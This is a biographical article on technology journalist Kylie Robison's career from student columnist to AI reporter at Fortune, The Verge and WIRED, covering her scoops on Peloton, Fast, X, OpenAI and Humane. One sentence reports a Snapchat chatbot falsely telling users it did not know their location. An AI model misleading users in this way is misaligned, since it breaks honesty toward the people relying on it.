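# Kylie Robison's career in technology journalism

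## Education, student journalism and Business Insider, 2019 to 2022

Kylie Robison is an American technology journalist based in San Francisco. At Fortune, The Verge and WIRED, she reported on OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs, which develop the most advanced general AI models. Since December 2025 she has worked at Core Memory, journalist Ashlee Vance's science and technology publication. In journalism, a beat is the subject or set of companies that an editor assigns a reporter to follow continuously, and a scoop is news that one reporter or outlet publishes before any other.

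| Dates | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Spring to December 2020 | The State Hornet (student newspaper) | Technology writer and columnist |
| By November 2021 to mid-2022 | Business Insider | Reporter, cloud technology desk |
| By September 2022 to April 2024 | Fortune | Technology reporter; senior reporter from November 2023 |
| May 2024 to early 2025 | The Verge | Senior AI reporter |
| About March to September 2025 | WIRED | Senior correspondent |
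| Autumn 2025 | None (KylieBytes.com) | Independent writer |
| From December 2025 | Core Memory | Reporter |

Most of these dates come from Talking Biz News, a trade site on business journalism where Chris Roush posts notices of hirings and departures. *Robison promoted to senior tech reporter at Fortune* (Roush, 2023) covers her promotion, and *Fortune’s Robison departing for new opportunity* (Roush, 2024) covers her exit. The oldest article on her Fortune author page, *Kylie Robison*, is from September 1, 2022. Talking Biz News' *The Verge hires Robison to cover artificial intelligence* gives her start date as May 6. *Senior correspondent Robison departs Wired* (Roush, 2025) dates her arrival at WIRED to six months before the end of September. *Robison joins Vance’s Core Media* (Roush, 2025) and CodeTV's *Web Lunch* (2026) give different names for the same company, Core Media and Core Memory.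 Her start at Business Insider is the least certain entry in the table because it depends on crediting her with a November 2021 investigation.

### Sacramento State and The State Hornet

Nearly everything known about Robison's education comes from her farewell instalment of *KYLIEBYTES*, published in The State Hornet in December 2020. She applied to community college on a whim and stumbled, in her word, through the first year as a first-generation college student. She started in early childhood education because she wanted to teach coding to underrepresented young people, then changed to business. In the fall of 2019 she began studying business management information systems, a degree that combines business and computing, at Sacramento State.

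She had been writing for much longer than that. A Tumblr blog about her life had drawn 20,000 followers by her count, and it gave her the idea that writing might be a career. Over the winter break after her first semester at Sacramento State, she looked for somewhere to write about technology and noticed that The State Hornet, the university's student-run newspaper, had no technology reporting. She emailed an application to cover the subject, but the paper didn't take applications. Students wrote for it by enrolling in a class.

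In the second week of the semester, Robison changed her whole schedule to make room for the newspaper, taking a required finance class at 7 a.m. The newspaper brought her load to 18 units, and she also had a part-time job and was president of a club. She wrote that everyone tried to talk her out of it. Because no one else at the paper covered technology, she had her own beat from the start, which few beginners get.

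Robison sat at the opinion section's table with Shiavon Chatman, the opinion editor, and Margherita Beale, the editor-in-chief. In her farewell column, she credited both with showing her what made journalism worth doing. Stu VanAirsdale, who advised the newsroom, revised her entire résumé before she looked for work.

### The original KylieBytes column

Robison introduced *KylieBytes*, her column in The State Hornet, as a column on technology and its impact on society. Her February 19, 2020, column was about TikTok. The US government was then investigating whether the app's Beijing-based owner, ByteDance, might be passing Americans' data to the Chinese government, and the Army had forbidden soldiers to use it. Robison thought the facts were thin and some of the suspicion xenophobic. She cited Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that obtained the data of millions of Facebook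 users without their consent, as a reason for Americans to worry about data misuse at home first. She advised readers not to trust any free platform with personal data, and concluded that TikTok users were "probably safe".

The argument is weaker than its tone suggests. Robison interviewed nobody, and her main evidence in TikTok's defense is the word of its chief executive, who had told The New York Times that he would refuse a request for data from China's leader, and who said that the company kept no servers in China. A reader called Efe made the obvious reply in the comments that people were worried about the Communist Party's legal power over Chinese companies, whatever an executive might promise. Efe added that American agencies probably had some similar power too.

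In March she wrote about whether smartphones spread the coronavirus. Her State Hornet staff page, *Kylie Robison*, lists three more columns from the fall. One was a guide to customizing the iPhone's home screen. Another, dated September 9, was about the digital divide, the gap between people with and without internet access. It started from the idea that Wi-Fi is a fundamental right and a figure of 14.5 million Americans who could not get online.

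By October she was doing more reporting. For her October 26 *KYLIEBYTES* column in The State Hornet, about online learning, she posted on social media that she was having a hard semester and asked whether others were too. Dozens of students answered. She sorted their complaints into three: professors were teaching less, they were assigning more work, and they made no allowance for how the pandemic had changed students' lives. She quoted five students by name from Instagram messages and emails. One was taking her classes from Gujarat, India, twelve and a half hours ahead of Sacramento, and had nearly missed a math exam because of her internet connection. Others had jobs that left them little time for the extra assignments.

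A call for complaints attracts people who have them, so the column cannot show how common the trouble was. It also quotes no professor. But unlike the TikTok column, it offers testimony that readers could not have found elsewhere. Robison got that testimony by asking openly, whereas at Business Insider she would depend on anonymous employees and leaked messages.

### The student press convention

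About a quarter of the way through Robison's first semester at The State Hornet, the paper sent her, Beale and several other editors to San Francisco for the convention of the Associated Collegiate Press (ACP), a student media organization. The convention took place at the end of February 2020, and ACP's *2020 Best of Show / College Media Convention / SF* (2020) gives February 29 as the date of the awards. News of the coronavirus was getting worse that week.

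There she met Biz Carson, who wrote for the technology news site Protocol, and Michael Calore of WIRED, whom she would work with five years later. She and Beale also attended a forum where a journalist from NPR, the American public radio network, said that nobody without a master's degree in journalism from an Ivy League university would ever work at a major publication. Robison recalled in The State Hornet that Beale was deflated.

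The claim soon proved false for both of them. By December, after less than a year on the job market, Beale was an assistant editor at Forbes. Robison was at Business Insider within about another year, and the notices of her later moves mention only her Sacramento State degree. Their cases disprove the "never", but they don't show how much such a degree helps. The farewell column ends with a list of lessons. It advises readers to let nobody keep them out of the industry, and to ask well-known journalists to critique their work, because most of them are friendly. Another lesson is just the word "attribution", written three times.

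The campus shut down shortly after the convention. Her first semester as a reporter turned into coverage of remote classes and the pandemic, and in December she left the paper, saying that she would continue KylieBytes on the newsletter platform Substack. (She used the name again for her own site in 2025.)

According to her page at The State Hornet, Robison expected to graduate in spring 2021 and planned a career in technology reporting. An undated Talking Biz News notice of her later move to Fortune calls her a Sacramento State graduate but gives no year. Neither source gives the date Business Insider hired her, and Roush's notices don't either. She had the job by November 2021 if the Peloton investigation of that month was hers.

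### Business Insider

Business Insider, then called Insider, put her on its cloud technology desk in San Francisco. Cloud technology is the computing power and software that companies rent over the internet. She covered software developers' communities and tools, and the startups that served them. The beat suited her degree in information systems. According to Talking Biz News, she also covered Amazon, Google, Robinhood and Square. The two pieces that the notice singles out are both about employees who believed their company was keeping something from them, and have little to do with developer tools.

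#### Pay at Peloton

On November 3, 2021, Insider published an investigation into pay at Peloton, which makes internet-connected exercise bikes. The two fullest summaries by other outlets, POPSUGAR's *Black Employees at Peloton Are Voicing Concerns Over Pay Disparity* and Rehfeldt (2021), in *Peloton Accused of Pay Disparity*, do not name its writer. The credit to Robison comes from Talking Biz News, which says she "uncovered allegations of pay inequity inside Peloton" and went on to detail the turmoil that followed.

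Four Black current and former employees spoke to Insider anonymously, and Insider reviewed internal documents and Slack screenshots. In September, members of Black@Peloton, an employee group of about 200 full-time staff, began comparing salaries on Slack. A woman with 11 years of experience in information technology said she earned $57,000. A colleague with eight years had negotiated an offer of $50,000 up to $51,000. One former employee, the only Black person on his team, asked a few white coworkers what they made and found that he was earning $15,000 less for what he believed was the same role and experience.

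The two complaints rest on different evidence. The Slack salaries are evidence about whether Peloton paid below the market. Only the comparisons with white coworkers are evidence about race, and those came from individuals who had each asked a handful of people. One current employee thought the company was "extremely cheap" with its staff regardless of race, but that Black workers felt it more because they made up most of the warehouse and customer support teams.

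Michael Gettlin, Peloton's vice president in charge of pay, told the employee group in October that the company did not pay below the competitive market rate. He said that two people at the same level could earn quite different amounts because of location and experience, but that two people doing the same work at the same level in the same city should not. He also said that Peloton had hired an outside consultant to study pay equity between January and March 2022. John Foley, the founder and chief executive, told staff that their pay was in the top 10% for similar roles. Insider compared Foley's compensation of $17.8 million for the 2021 fiscal year with the median employee's $56,084. None of this settled whether Peloton paid Black employees less for equal work, so the investigation's findings are allegations.

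#### The collapse of Fast

Talking Biz News also credits Robison with exposing "the implosion inside a Stripe-backed startup" but does not name the startup, which was Fast. *Leaked screenshots and audio reveal the implosion inside Stripe-backed Fast* (Robison, 2022), published on April 1, 2022, described the company's last full week.

Fast sold online shops a button that let customers pay in one click. It had raised more than $120 million, much of it in a round led by the payments company Stripe, and its chief executive, Domm Holland, called himself the fastest CEO in the world. Other reporters had covered problems at Fast before Robison's article. An NPR investigation published in February 2022, and summarized in NPR's *Fast, the easy checkout startup, shuts down after burning through investors' money*, reported that the checkout product was spotty, that Fast had hired engineers in Nigeria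 to build an early version and then abruptly fired them, and that Holland's previous company, an Australian towing startup, had ended in liquidation. The technology publication The Information reported that Fast's 2021 revenue was about $600,000. It also reported that Fast was spending $10 million a month, according to FinTech Futures' *Stripe-backed one-click checkout fintech Fast folds*.

The Information had the news of the layoffs as well. On Wednesday, March 30, Malique Morris and Kate Clark reported in The Information that Holland was telling potential investors that he planned to cut hundreds of jobs. He was trying to raise another $100 million at a valuation of $450 million, below the $500 million of the previous round. (Accounts of Fast's value conflict: FinTech Futures put it above $1 billion after that round.)

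Robison opened her article by crediting The Information, then reported what happened inside Fast after the news came out. Employees had sent her screenshots of a Slack channel that included 440 of the company's 450 Slack users. They complained in the channel that outsiders knew more about Fast than they did, and asked their leaders to tell them whether they would have jobs the next day. Holland replied a full day later that he could share no update "without risking the process". One employee told Robison that only the engineers who kept the system running were still working.

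Her strongest material was leaked audio of a company meeting on March 25, five days before The Information's report. Employees at the meeting asked why their performance reviews, and the raises that depended on them, kept being delayed. Holland told them that Fast was already spending its investors' money too quickly and that spending it faster was "almost a non-option". When an employee asked whether people should be looking for new work, he answered that fundraising limited how open he could be. The recording shows that management had been holding back raises for lack of cash while telling staff little about why.

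Fast closed the following Tuesday, April 5. FinTech Futures credited The Information with first reporting the closure and Business Insider with first reporting Holland's email to employees. The Information's story was by Jessica Lessin and Morris. In its daily newsletter, Business Insider reported from a leaked screenshot that Friday would be everyone's last day and that most of the engineers could move to Affirm, a lending company. Holland then read the email aloud at a staff meeting and abruptly ended the call. The newsletter names no reporter, but Robison's editor-in-chief, Matt Turner, said she had been covering the collapse all week.

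Turner interviewed her about it for another newsletter, Turner and Erb, in *Inside the implosion at the checkout startup Fast*. Her sources blamed Fast for mistaking hiring for growth. The company would recruit a team first and then tell it, with little direction, to build the next big feature. They also described an overconfident chief executive whom few people told no. Although one source had warned her that week that Fast would probably lay off everyone, the closure surprised her because she had not expected Holland to give up the business so easily. She was most struck that 60% of operating costs went to payroll, a figure her own article credited to The Information.

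Strictly speaking, her scoops on Fast were the Slack messages, the recording and perhaps the closing email. The Information first reported the revenue, the planned layoffs and the shutdown, and NPR first reported Holland's history. Business Insider obscured this when it told newsletter readers that Insider had reported the planned cuts the week before, without mentioning The Information. Robison's article had been more careful. Within five months of publishing it, she was writing for Fortune, which had hired her to cover technology in general.

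## Fortune, 2022 to 2024: from Twitter to OpenAI

Robison's first nine stories at the business magazine Fortune appeared between September 1 and October 3, 2022. According to Fortune's list of her articles, they range from a hack at Uber to layoffs at the communications software company Twilio. Two are about Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and owns the workplace chat app Slack. Those stories continued her work on Business Insider's cloud desk. Alyson Shontell was Fortune's editor-in-chief. Robison's immediate editors are harder to identify because her articles list only the writers' names.

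Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and by winter Robison was writing mostly about Twitter and Salesforce, which owns Slack. Of the 15 headlines on Fortune's list of her articles from November 30, 2022, to January 5, 2023, six are about Salesforce or Slack and six are about Twitter. Both companies were laying off staff, which probably helped her find sources. In a newsletter that February, Robison (2023) wrote that Salesforce employees were leaking to the press "at an unforeseen pace". She ended her articles by inviting tips by email or on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

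### Leaks from Salesforce and Slack

On January 4, 2023, Salesforce announced that it would lay off 10% of its staff. The next day, Slack's executives spent an hour answering employees' questions, and Fortune obtained an audio recording. *Leaked Slack all-hands meeting reveals a ‘strong culture clash’ and growing rift* (Robison, 2023) reports that one employee bluntly asked how Slack could keep its values inside a company that seemed to disregard them. Stewart Butterfield, Slack's founder and outgoing chief executive, admitted that he "wasn't very successful" at joining the two cultures. He told the staff that it was not integration if Salesforce took in nothing of Slack's culture. "It's just the elimination," he said. Salesforce declined to comment.

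A year later, *Salesforce and Slack ‘pause all hiring’ in tech and product divisions* (Robison, 2024) cited a memo in which Ross Harmes, chief of staff to Slack's chief technology officer, told colleagues that Salesforce would pause all hiring in its technology and product divisions. Salesforce did not dispute the memo's authenticity but told Robison that it was "not freezing hiring in any departments", a denial that Fortune included in the headline.

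The recording is better evidence than the memo because it captured the chief executive describing his own failure. Harmes, a Slack manager, was passing on a decision and partly guessing about it; he wrote that he "would assume" the pause would last at least a quarter. His memo proves what he told his colleagues, but not what Salesforce had decided.

### Scoops on Twitter and X

Robison reported on December 22, 2022, that Twitter had laid off more workers, including half of its policy team, while Musk was saying that the company would break even the next year. Two weeks later, she reported that thousands of people Twitter had already laid off were about to receive their severance agreements, months late. Musk renamed the company X in July 2023, and by that October the cuts had removed 75% of the staff.

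Fortune's biography of Robison highlights three scoops about Twitter. The earliest was the departure of Ella Irwin, the head of trust and safety, whose department decided what users could post. *Twitter’s head of trust and safety Ella Irwin has resigned* (Robison, 2023) was published on June 1 and cited unnamed sources. Reuters shares credit for the scoop. Engadget's *Twitter's head of safety and content moderation has left the company* attributed the resignation to Reuters and credited Fortune with reporting earlier that Irwin's Slack account was no longer active. Irwin confirmed her resignation to both Reuters and Fortune.

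The scoop about headlines was more clearly hers. On August 21, 2023, Robison (2023) reported in *Elon Musk plans to remove headlines from news articles shared on X* that links to articles would soon show only a picture. She had seen internal material, which she did not describe, and had one source who knew the plan. The source said that Musk wanted to shorten posts so more would fit on a screen, that he hoped to discourage clickbait, and that advertisers disliked the idea. X did not immediately respond to her. About four hours after she published, Musk posted that the change was "coming from me directly". Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk’s X plans to remove headlines from links to news articles* (2023) credited Fortune. X made the change in October, according to *What the heck is going on with headlines on X?* (Robison, 2024).

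The third scoop relied on a single unnamed source. *X, formerly known as Twitter, will begin charging new users $1* (Robison, 2023) reported on October 17 that new users would have to pay $1 a year to post, reply or bookmark. X's support account confirmed it shortly afterwards. The fee at first applied only in New Zealand and the Philippines, and X described it as a test meant to deter bots that spread spam. One anonymous source is weak support for a story, but readers soon knew this one was true because it concerned what X would do that same day.

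Her reports from X's staff meetings are harder to check. *One year after the Twitter takeover* (Robison, 2023) covers an October meeting for the first anniversary of Musk's takeover. Neither Musk nor Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive, attended at headquarters. Yaccarino called the staff together for a more consequential meeting on November 20, shortly after X sued Media Matters, a group that monitors the media, for defamation. Media Matters had found advertisements for Apple and other brands next to pro-Nazi posts on X, and X accused it of manufacturing the images. Musk had also agreed with a post accusing Jews of hating white people, and many large advertisers had stopped buying ads.

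*Inside Linda Yaccarino’s X all-hands after Elon Musk’s platform sues Media Matters* (Robison, 2023) quotes Yaccarino at length, but Robison does not say whether she had a recording or an attendee's account. Yaccarino told employees that Media Matters had "gamed the system" and that no platform would get it right. When an employee asked how to make up for the lost advertising, she advised staff to travel only when critical and to look for new revenue. A source told Robison that the company had just tightened its travel policy to match. X did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

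### The interview with Mira Murati

Robison had written about AI from early on, mostly when another subject led to it. In December 2022 she reported on talks about AI by executives from Google and Apple. According to Fortune's list, she and Jeremy Kahn revealed in April 2023 that a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat falsely told users it did not know their location. That June she wrote two articles about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The cover of Fortune's October/November 2023 issue brought her more prominence than any of these articles.

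Robison and Lev-Ram (2023), in *Who is Mira Murati?*, interviewed OpenAI's chief technology officer, who managed the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Michal Lev-Ram was a special correspondent at Fortune. The two met Murati in a conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, moments after Altman had come in to collect his laptop. They do not explain how they got the interview. One likely reason for it is that Murati was new to Fortune's annual list of the most powerful women in business, which came out the same day. OpenAI also had products to promote. The first questions are about a new version of DALL-E and a voice feature for ChatGPT, which Murati demonstrated on her phone by asking for an interesting fact. (Honey never spoils.)

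In the interview, Robison and Lev-Ram described an arms race with Google and others since ChatGPT's release and asked Murati about its downsides. She named "a race to the bottom on safety". When the interviewers remarked that this was a big downside, she agreed and said that each company had to commit to resisting the pressure. She thought OpenAI had the right incentives to do so. She also considered competition good in itself because it led to progress and better products, but saw a danger in companies that cared only about competing.

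They then asked whether those incentives could survive faster competition and investors who expected a return. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit research lab and set up a for-profit company in 2019, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization. Murati was confident in "the structure of our incentives" and thought OpenAI's partners were well aligned with it. She was less sure that OpenAI could predict what new abilities its models would develop, or get ahead of the risks of releasing them.

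In the published interview, the interviewers did not challenge the answer about structure and moved on to how OpenAI tests its products. They may have pressed harder in the full conversation, which Fortune edited for length. Murati described a cycle in which outside or internal specialists look for ways to misuse a prototype, OpenAI adds restrictions, and staff then check that the product is still useful. DALL-E 3, for example, rejected some requests for faces. She expected OpenAI to loosen such rules as it learned more. She said OpenAI did not have a solution for paying the writers and publishers whose work trains the models.

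The last question was about the divide between people who expect AI to bring utopia and people who expect it to threaten human existence. Murati thought both outcomes were possible and was optimistic. She considered the chance of "the end of civilization" small, but large enough to be "very much worth thinking about". Earlier she had compared regulating dangerous AI to regulating nuclear weapons. She also believed in the company's goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. When Lev-Ram introduced the cover story to newsletter readers in Lev-Ram and Abrams (2023), *Meet the 34-year-old CTO behind OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, she put Murati's warning about the end of civilization near the top.

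### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

Fortune promoted Robison to senior technology reporter in mid-November. Roush described her beat as Twitter and technology. Two days after his notice, on Friday, November 17, OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it and made Murati interim chief executive.

Fortune returned to the interview when Murati suddenly took charge of OpenAI six weeks after it appeared. Robison (2023) linked to it at the end of her report on the firing, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. By the next day, Fortune (2023) was promoting an article that drew on the interview for hints about how Murati would lead. On Monday, Hinchliffe and Abrams (2023) quoted her answers again in *OpenAI’s 34-year-old CTO Mira Murati was briefly at the center*, published in Fortune's newsletter on women in business.

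By then Murati had already lost the job. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video streaming site Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that OpenAI rehired Altman within five days of firing him. The interview was therefore soon out of date as a forecast of Murati's leadership, but it remained useful as a record of how confident one of OpenAI's top executives was in the company's structure just before that structure failed in public. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. When the board fired Altman, Microsoft and other investors worked to get him back, a conflict close to the one Robison and Lev-Ram had asked about.

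Robison's own reports on the crisis were quick summaries of public statements and other people's scoops. She covered the firing using OpenAI's blog post, posts on X, and reporting by Reed Albergotti, Kara Swisher and Eric Newcomer. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) relied on The Information for Shear's appointment and on Bloomberg's report minutes earlier that Murati had been trying to rehire Altman. A photo caption directly under the headline about Murati's replacement still described her plan as current.

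Robison had far better access at X than at OpenAI. On the Monday when most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft, she published Yaccarino's remarks to X's staff. Fortune had also released a special digital issue about Musk, which included a long article by Robison on how Twitter became X (Fortune, 2023). Kahn wrote the article that Fortune recommended most highly among its coverage of the OpenAI crisis, about Microsoft's power over OpenAI.

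### After the crisis

In December, Robison wrote several stories about OpenAI. On December 2, she and Geoff Colvin argued that Amazon's investment in Anthropic, a rival AI lab, looked more important after the trouble at OpenAI. Five days later, she covered Helen Toner, one of two women OpenAI had replaced on its board. Toner said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, said the lesson of the affair was not to have "weird corporate structures."

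On December 12 the investor Vinod Khosla told her that the risk of a sentient AI killing everyone was "not worthy of conversation". Murati, by contrast, had judged the danger small but still worth a great deal of thought. Khosla was also dismissing a narrower risk, since Murati's warning did not depend on sentience and an AI system might cause a catastrophe without being sentient.

Some of the people on her old beats had also moved into AI. In November 2022 she had reported that Salesforce employees were "shocked" when Bret Taylor, the co-chief executive, resigned. In February 2024 she reported exclusively that Taylor and Clay Bavor, a longtime Google executive, had raised $110 million for a startup selling AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a business. Taylor was OpenAI's chair by then, and a second article that day covered his promise to recuse himself where the two companies'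 interests overlapped. Musk, whom she covered as the owner of X, had co-founded OpenAI and started his own AI company, xAI.

Her last magazine feature at Fortune, published on March 28, was a profile of Runway, a startup that makes AI video tools. OpenAI had announced Sora, which generates video from text, the month before. Runway's chief executive said he was waiting with "a sling and a stone", comparing his company to David and OpenAI, then worth $86 billion, to Goliath.

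### Counting the headlines

The table counts the dated headlines on Fortune's list to show how Robison's subject changed. A headline counts as Twitter/X if it names Twitter, X or Musk, and as AI if it names AI or a company that mainly makes AI models.

| Period | Headlines | Twitter/X | AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 5 to September 28, 2023 | 26 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| December 1 to 29, 2023 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
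| January 2 to 31, 2024 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| February 6 to April 12, 2024 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

(One headline in the last row counts under both subjects.)

AI's share of her headlines rose from 15% in the summer of 2023 to 50% in the last ten weeks, while X's fell from 54% to 25%. The numbers are small, and a headline can mislead about an article. Two of the four AI headlines from the summer mention AI only in passing, one because Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, had called San Francisco the "number one A.I. city". The rule also leaves out three later headlines with some connection to AI, on Nvidia's chips, Altman's stake in Reddit, and Reddit's sale of data to Google. Including them would bring AI to 11 of the last 16.

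Nine of Robison's 11 headlines on Fortune's list for December are about AI. None of January's are, and half of that month's are about X or Musk. The crisis at OpenAI seems to have led her to cover AI for a few weeks, after which she returned to her usual companies. A steadier shift to AI began in February, with her coverage of Taylor's startup and Sora.

### Departure

Robison's final newsletter, on April 12, 2024, was about Musk's wish to let paying users of X write their posts with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Five days later, Roush reported that she was leaving Fortune. He described her beat as Twitter and technology, but he had used the same words in his November notice, so this is weak evidence of what she was covering by the end. She was leaving for The Verge, to cover AI full time. When The Verge announced her hiring, it cited the Runway profile and the OpenAI cover story, and credited the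 cover story to her without mentioning Lev-Ram.

Robison also shares a byline with Leo Schwartz on a Fortune feature dated December 17, 2024, eight months after she left. It covers the final hours of Bob Lee, creator of the payment service Cash App, and his ties to the technology founder who stabbed him to death. She and Schwartz first published it on April 25, 2023, when the founder had only been charged. The December headline differs mainly in reporting the founder's murder conviction.

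## The Verge, 2024 to 2025: reporting on AI full time

Robison started at The Verge on May 6, 2024, as its senior AI reporter. Editor-in-chief Nilay Patel had announced her hiring on April 30. She was to lead the site's AI coverage and work closely with its policy and technology teams. According to Talking Biz News, her beat included the people and companies shaping AI, how they developed it, how consumers and creators used it, and how it was changing the world "for good and for ill".

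The announcement listed her regular scoops about X first among her qualifications, ahead of the OpenAI cover story and the Runway profile. Patel praised her "infectious energy and ability to break news", so he probably valued her sources and speed more than any specialist knowledge of AI. She got her best-known stories at The Verge as she had when covering X, by finding insiders who would describe what a company was doing or planning before the company made it public.

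### The daily beat

Much of the job was quicker coverage of public news. In April 2025, for example, she wrote a short post about a 29-page petition to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. A coalition of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic leaders wanted him to investigate OpenAI's attempt to change its corporate structure. They accused the company of abandoning its duties as a charity and letting private interests, especially Microsoft, profit from something it had promised to the public. Murati had defended the existing structure to Robison and Lev-Ram in 2023.

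Murati had since left OpenAI and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. In another post that spring, Robison noted that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, seemed to have joined Murati there.

Product launches were a third part of the beat, and they could come very quickly. In December 2024 OpenAI announced something new on each of 12 working days. Robison's product coverage ranged from a teaser for a mobile version of NotebookLM, Google's tool for taking notes on documents, to an article headlined "Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks". (Benchmarks are the standard tests that companies use to compare their models.)

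### Humane's sales figures

Three months after she started, Robison published her main story about a company's finances. It was about Humane, a startup founded by former Apple employees, which had begun selling its AI Pin in April 2024. The pin was a $699 device worn on clothing that could send texts, make calls and take photos, and Humane marketed it as an alternative to a smartphone. Marques Brownlee, an influential technology reviewer, called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed".

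On August 7, Robison reported on Humane's sales and returns, drawing on internal sales data and a source with direct knowledge of both. Customers had returned more pins between May and August than they had bought, she wrote in a passage quoted by Gruber (2024) on his blog Daring Fireball. About 8,000 pins remained unreturned in June, and closer to 7,000 by the day she published. Humane had hoped to ship about 100,000 in the first year, according to Quartz, and had shipped around 10,000 pins and accessories in four months.

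Robison also reported that each return cost Humane more than the refund. Because of a limitation involving T-Mobile, the phone network the pin used, the company couldn't refurbish and resell returned pins, so they became electronic waste.

Silicon Republic's *The Humane AI Pin is facing a wave of product returns* (2024) gives figures from her story of more than $9 million in lifetime sales, more than $1 million in returns and about 1,000 cancelled orders. The returns figure fits the unit counts only loosely, since $1 million is the price of about 1,400 pins, while 10,000 shipped and 7,000 still with customers would mean about 3,000 returned. Part of the gap may come from the accessories included in the 10,000, or from different cutoff dates. Despite the gap, both sets of figures show a product selling far below its maker's target and being returned in large numbers.

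### Orion

On October 24, 2024, Robison and Tom Warren, who covered Microsoft for The Verge, reported that OpenAI planned to launch its next leading model, code-named Orion, by December. The Information had already reported the model's existence, and Robison and Warren added a schedule and a plan for the release.

An unnamed source familiar with the plan told the reporters that OpenAI would first give Orion to companies it worked closely with, so that they could build their own products and features, rather than release it widely through ChatGPT as it had its previous two models. A second unnamed source said that engineers at Microsoft were preparing to host Orion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as early as November. People inside OpenAI saw Orion as the successor to GPT-4, but the reporters couldn't establish whether the company would call it GPT-5.

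Altman replied about two hours later under Robison's X post about the article. "Fake news out of control," he wrote. He said he was offended that the media would "print random fantasy" and promised that there was "plenty of great stuff coming your way". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024), he didn't usually comment so harshly on press reports. Orion is a winter constellation, and Altman had encouraged the speculation himself by posting that he was excited for "the winter constellations to rise soon".

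His reply didn't make clear which part of the article he was denying, as VentureBeat pointed out in *OpenAI CEO calls GPT-5 Orion report ‘fake news out of control’*. He might have meant the model, the date or the plan for partners. An OpenAI spokesperson was more specific in an email to TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Says It Won't Release a Model Called Orion This Year*: "We don't have plans to release a model code-named Orion this year." The spokesperson denied the date but not the model's existence. OpenAI told The Verge the same thing.

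OpenAI's 12 days of announcements in December did not include Orion. On February 12, 2025, Altman wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI would next ship GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally". The company released it on February 27 (*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025). Readers can therefore check most of the October article against what happened.

| Reported in October 2024 | What happened |
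|---|---|
| OpenAI had a model code-named Orion | Altman confirmed the name on February 12, 2025 |
| It would launch by December | OpenAI released it on February 27, 2025 |
| Partner companies would get it first | ChatGPT subscribers on the $200-a-month plan and paying developers got it on the same day |
| Microsoft was preparing to host it from as early as November | Unconfirmed; OpenAI's release post mentions Azure only as the place where it trained the model |
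| OpenAI might not call it GPT-5 | OpenAI called it GPT-4.5 |

The article was right about the model and wrong about the date, which was its main news. The partner plan didn't survive either, although most ChatGPT users did have to wait. (Altman's explanation was that OpenAI was short of computing capacity.)

Robison and Warren's sources may have described a real plan that OpenAI later changed. In *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Kahn (2025) reports that, according to two former employees, OpenAI originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but the model never showed the across-the-board improvement that the name would have implied. OpenAI could easily have missed a date it had given its partners while waiting for the model to improve. But Kahn's sources did not mention a December launch, so this is only a plausible explanation. Altman's "random fantasy" remark still looks worse in hindsight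 than his spokesperson's email, because the model was real and OpenAI released it four months later.

Orion was also less of an advance than the October report had led readers to expect. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 38.2% for the older GPT-4o. On a mathematics competition it scored 36.7%, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering, scored 87.3%. OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. In the technical paper released with the model, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", meaning that it was not among the most advanced AI models. OpenAI deleted the line within hours, and Kahn could not find out why.

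OpenAI gave the name GPT-5 to a different system in August 2025. On May 28, 2026, it announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in 30 days.

### OpenAI's social network

Robison's last big scoop at The Verge involved the two companies she had covered most, X and OpenAI. On April 15, 2025, she and her colleague Alex Heath reported in *OpenAI is building a social network* (Robison and Heath, 2025) that OpenAI was working on a social network similar to X. Citing "multiple sources familiar with the matter", they described an internal prototype with a social feed, built around ChatGPT's image generator. Altman had been privately asking people outside the company what they thought of it. An OpenAI spokesperson did not respond in time for publication.

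The focus on images made sense because OpenAI had upgraded its image generator the month before, and users had started a craze for pictures in the style of a Japanese animation studio. ChatGPT was the most downloaded app in the world that month. Robison and Heath did not know whether OpenAI would release the network as a separate app or put it inside ChatGPT.

They expected the project to worsen Altman's feud with Musk. As quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI is Building a Social Network* (2025), they recalled that Musk had made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February, and that Altman had responded by offering to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. They also reported that Meta was planning a social feed for its own AI app. When the first reports of that app appeared, Altman had written on X, "ok fine maybe we'll do a social app," which now seemed more like a hint than a joke.

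Other writers disagreed about whether an OpenAI social network was a good idea. Siegler, in *A ChatGPT Social Feed Makes Fun and Practical Sense*, credited Robison and Heath and supported the idea. Landymore, in *OpenAI Is Secretly Building a Social Network*, put "Oh God. Why?" under his headline. Several commenters on Slashdot guessed that OpenAI mainly wanted free text and conversation to train its models.

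The Verge may have had only a brief lead on the story. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly mulls launching a social network* (2025) credited both The Verge and CNBC, which reported the project on the same day. It also repeated a caution from The Verge's sources that OpenAI could still decide not to enter the market.

This report had better evidence behind it than the one on Orion's release plan. Several people had described something that already existed, and the article gave no launch date. But such a report is hard to prove wrong, because a company can test a prototype for years or quietly drop it.

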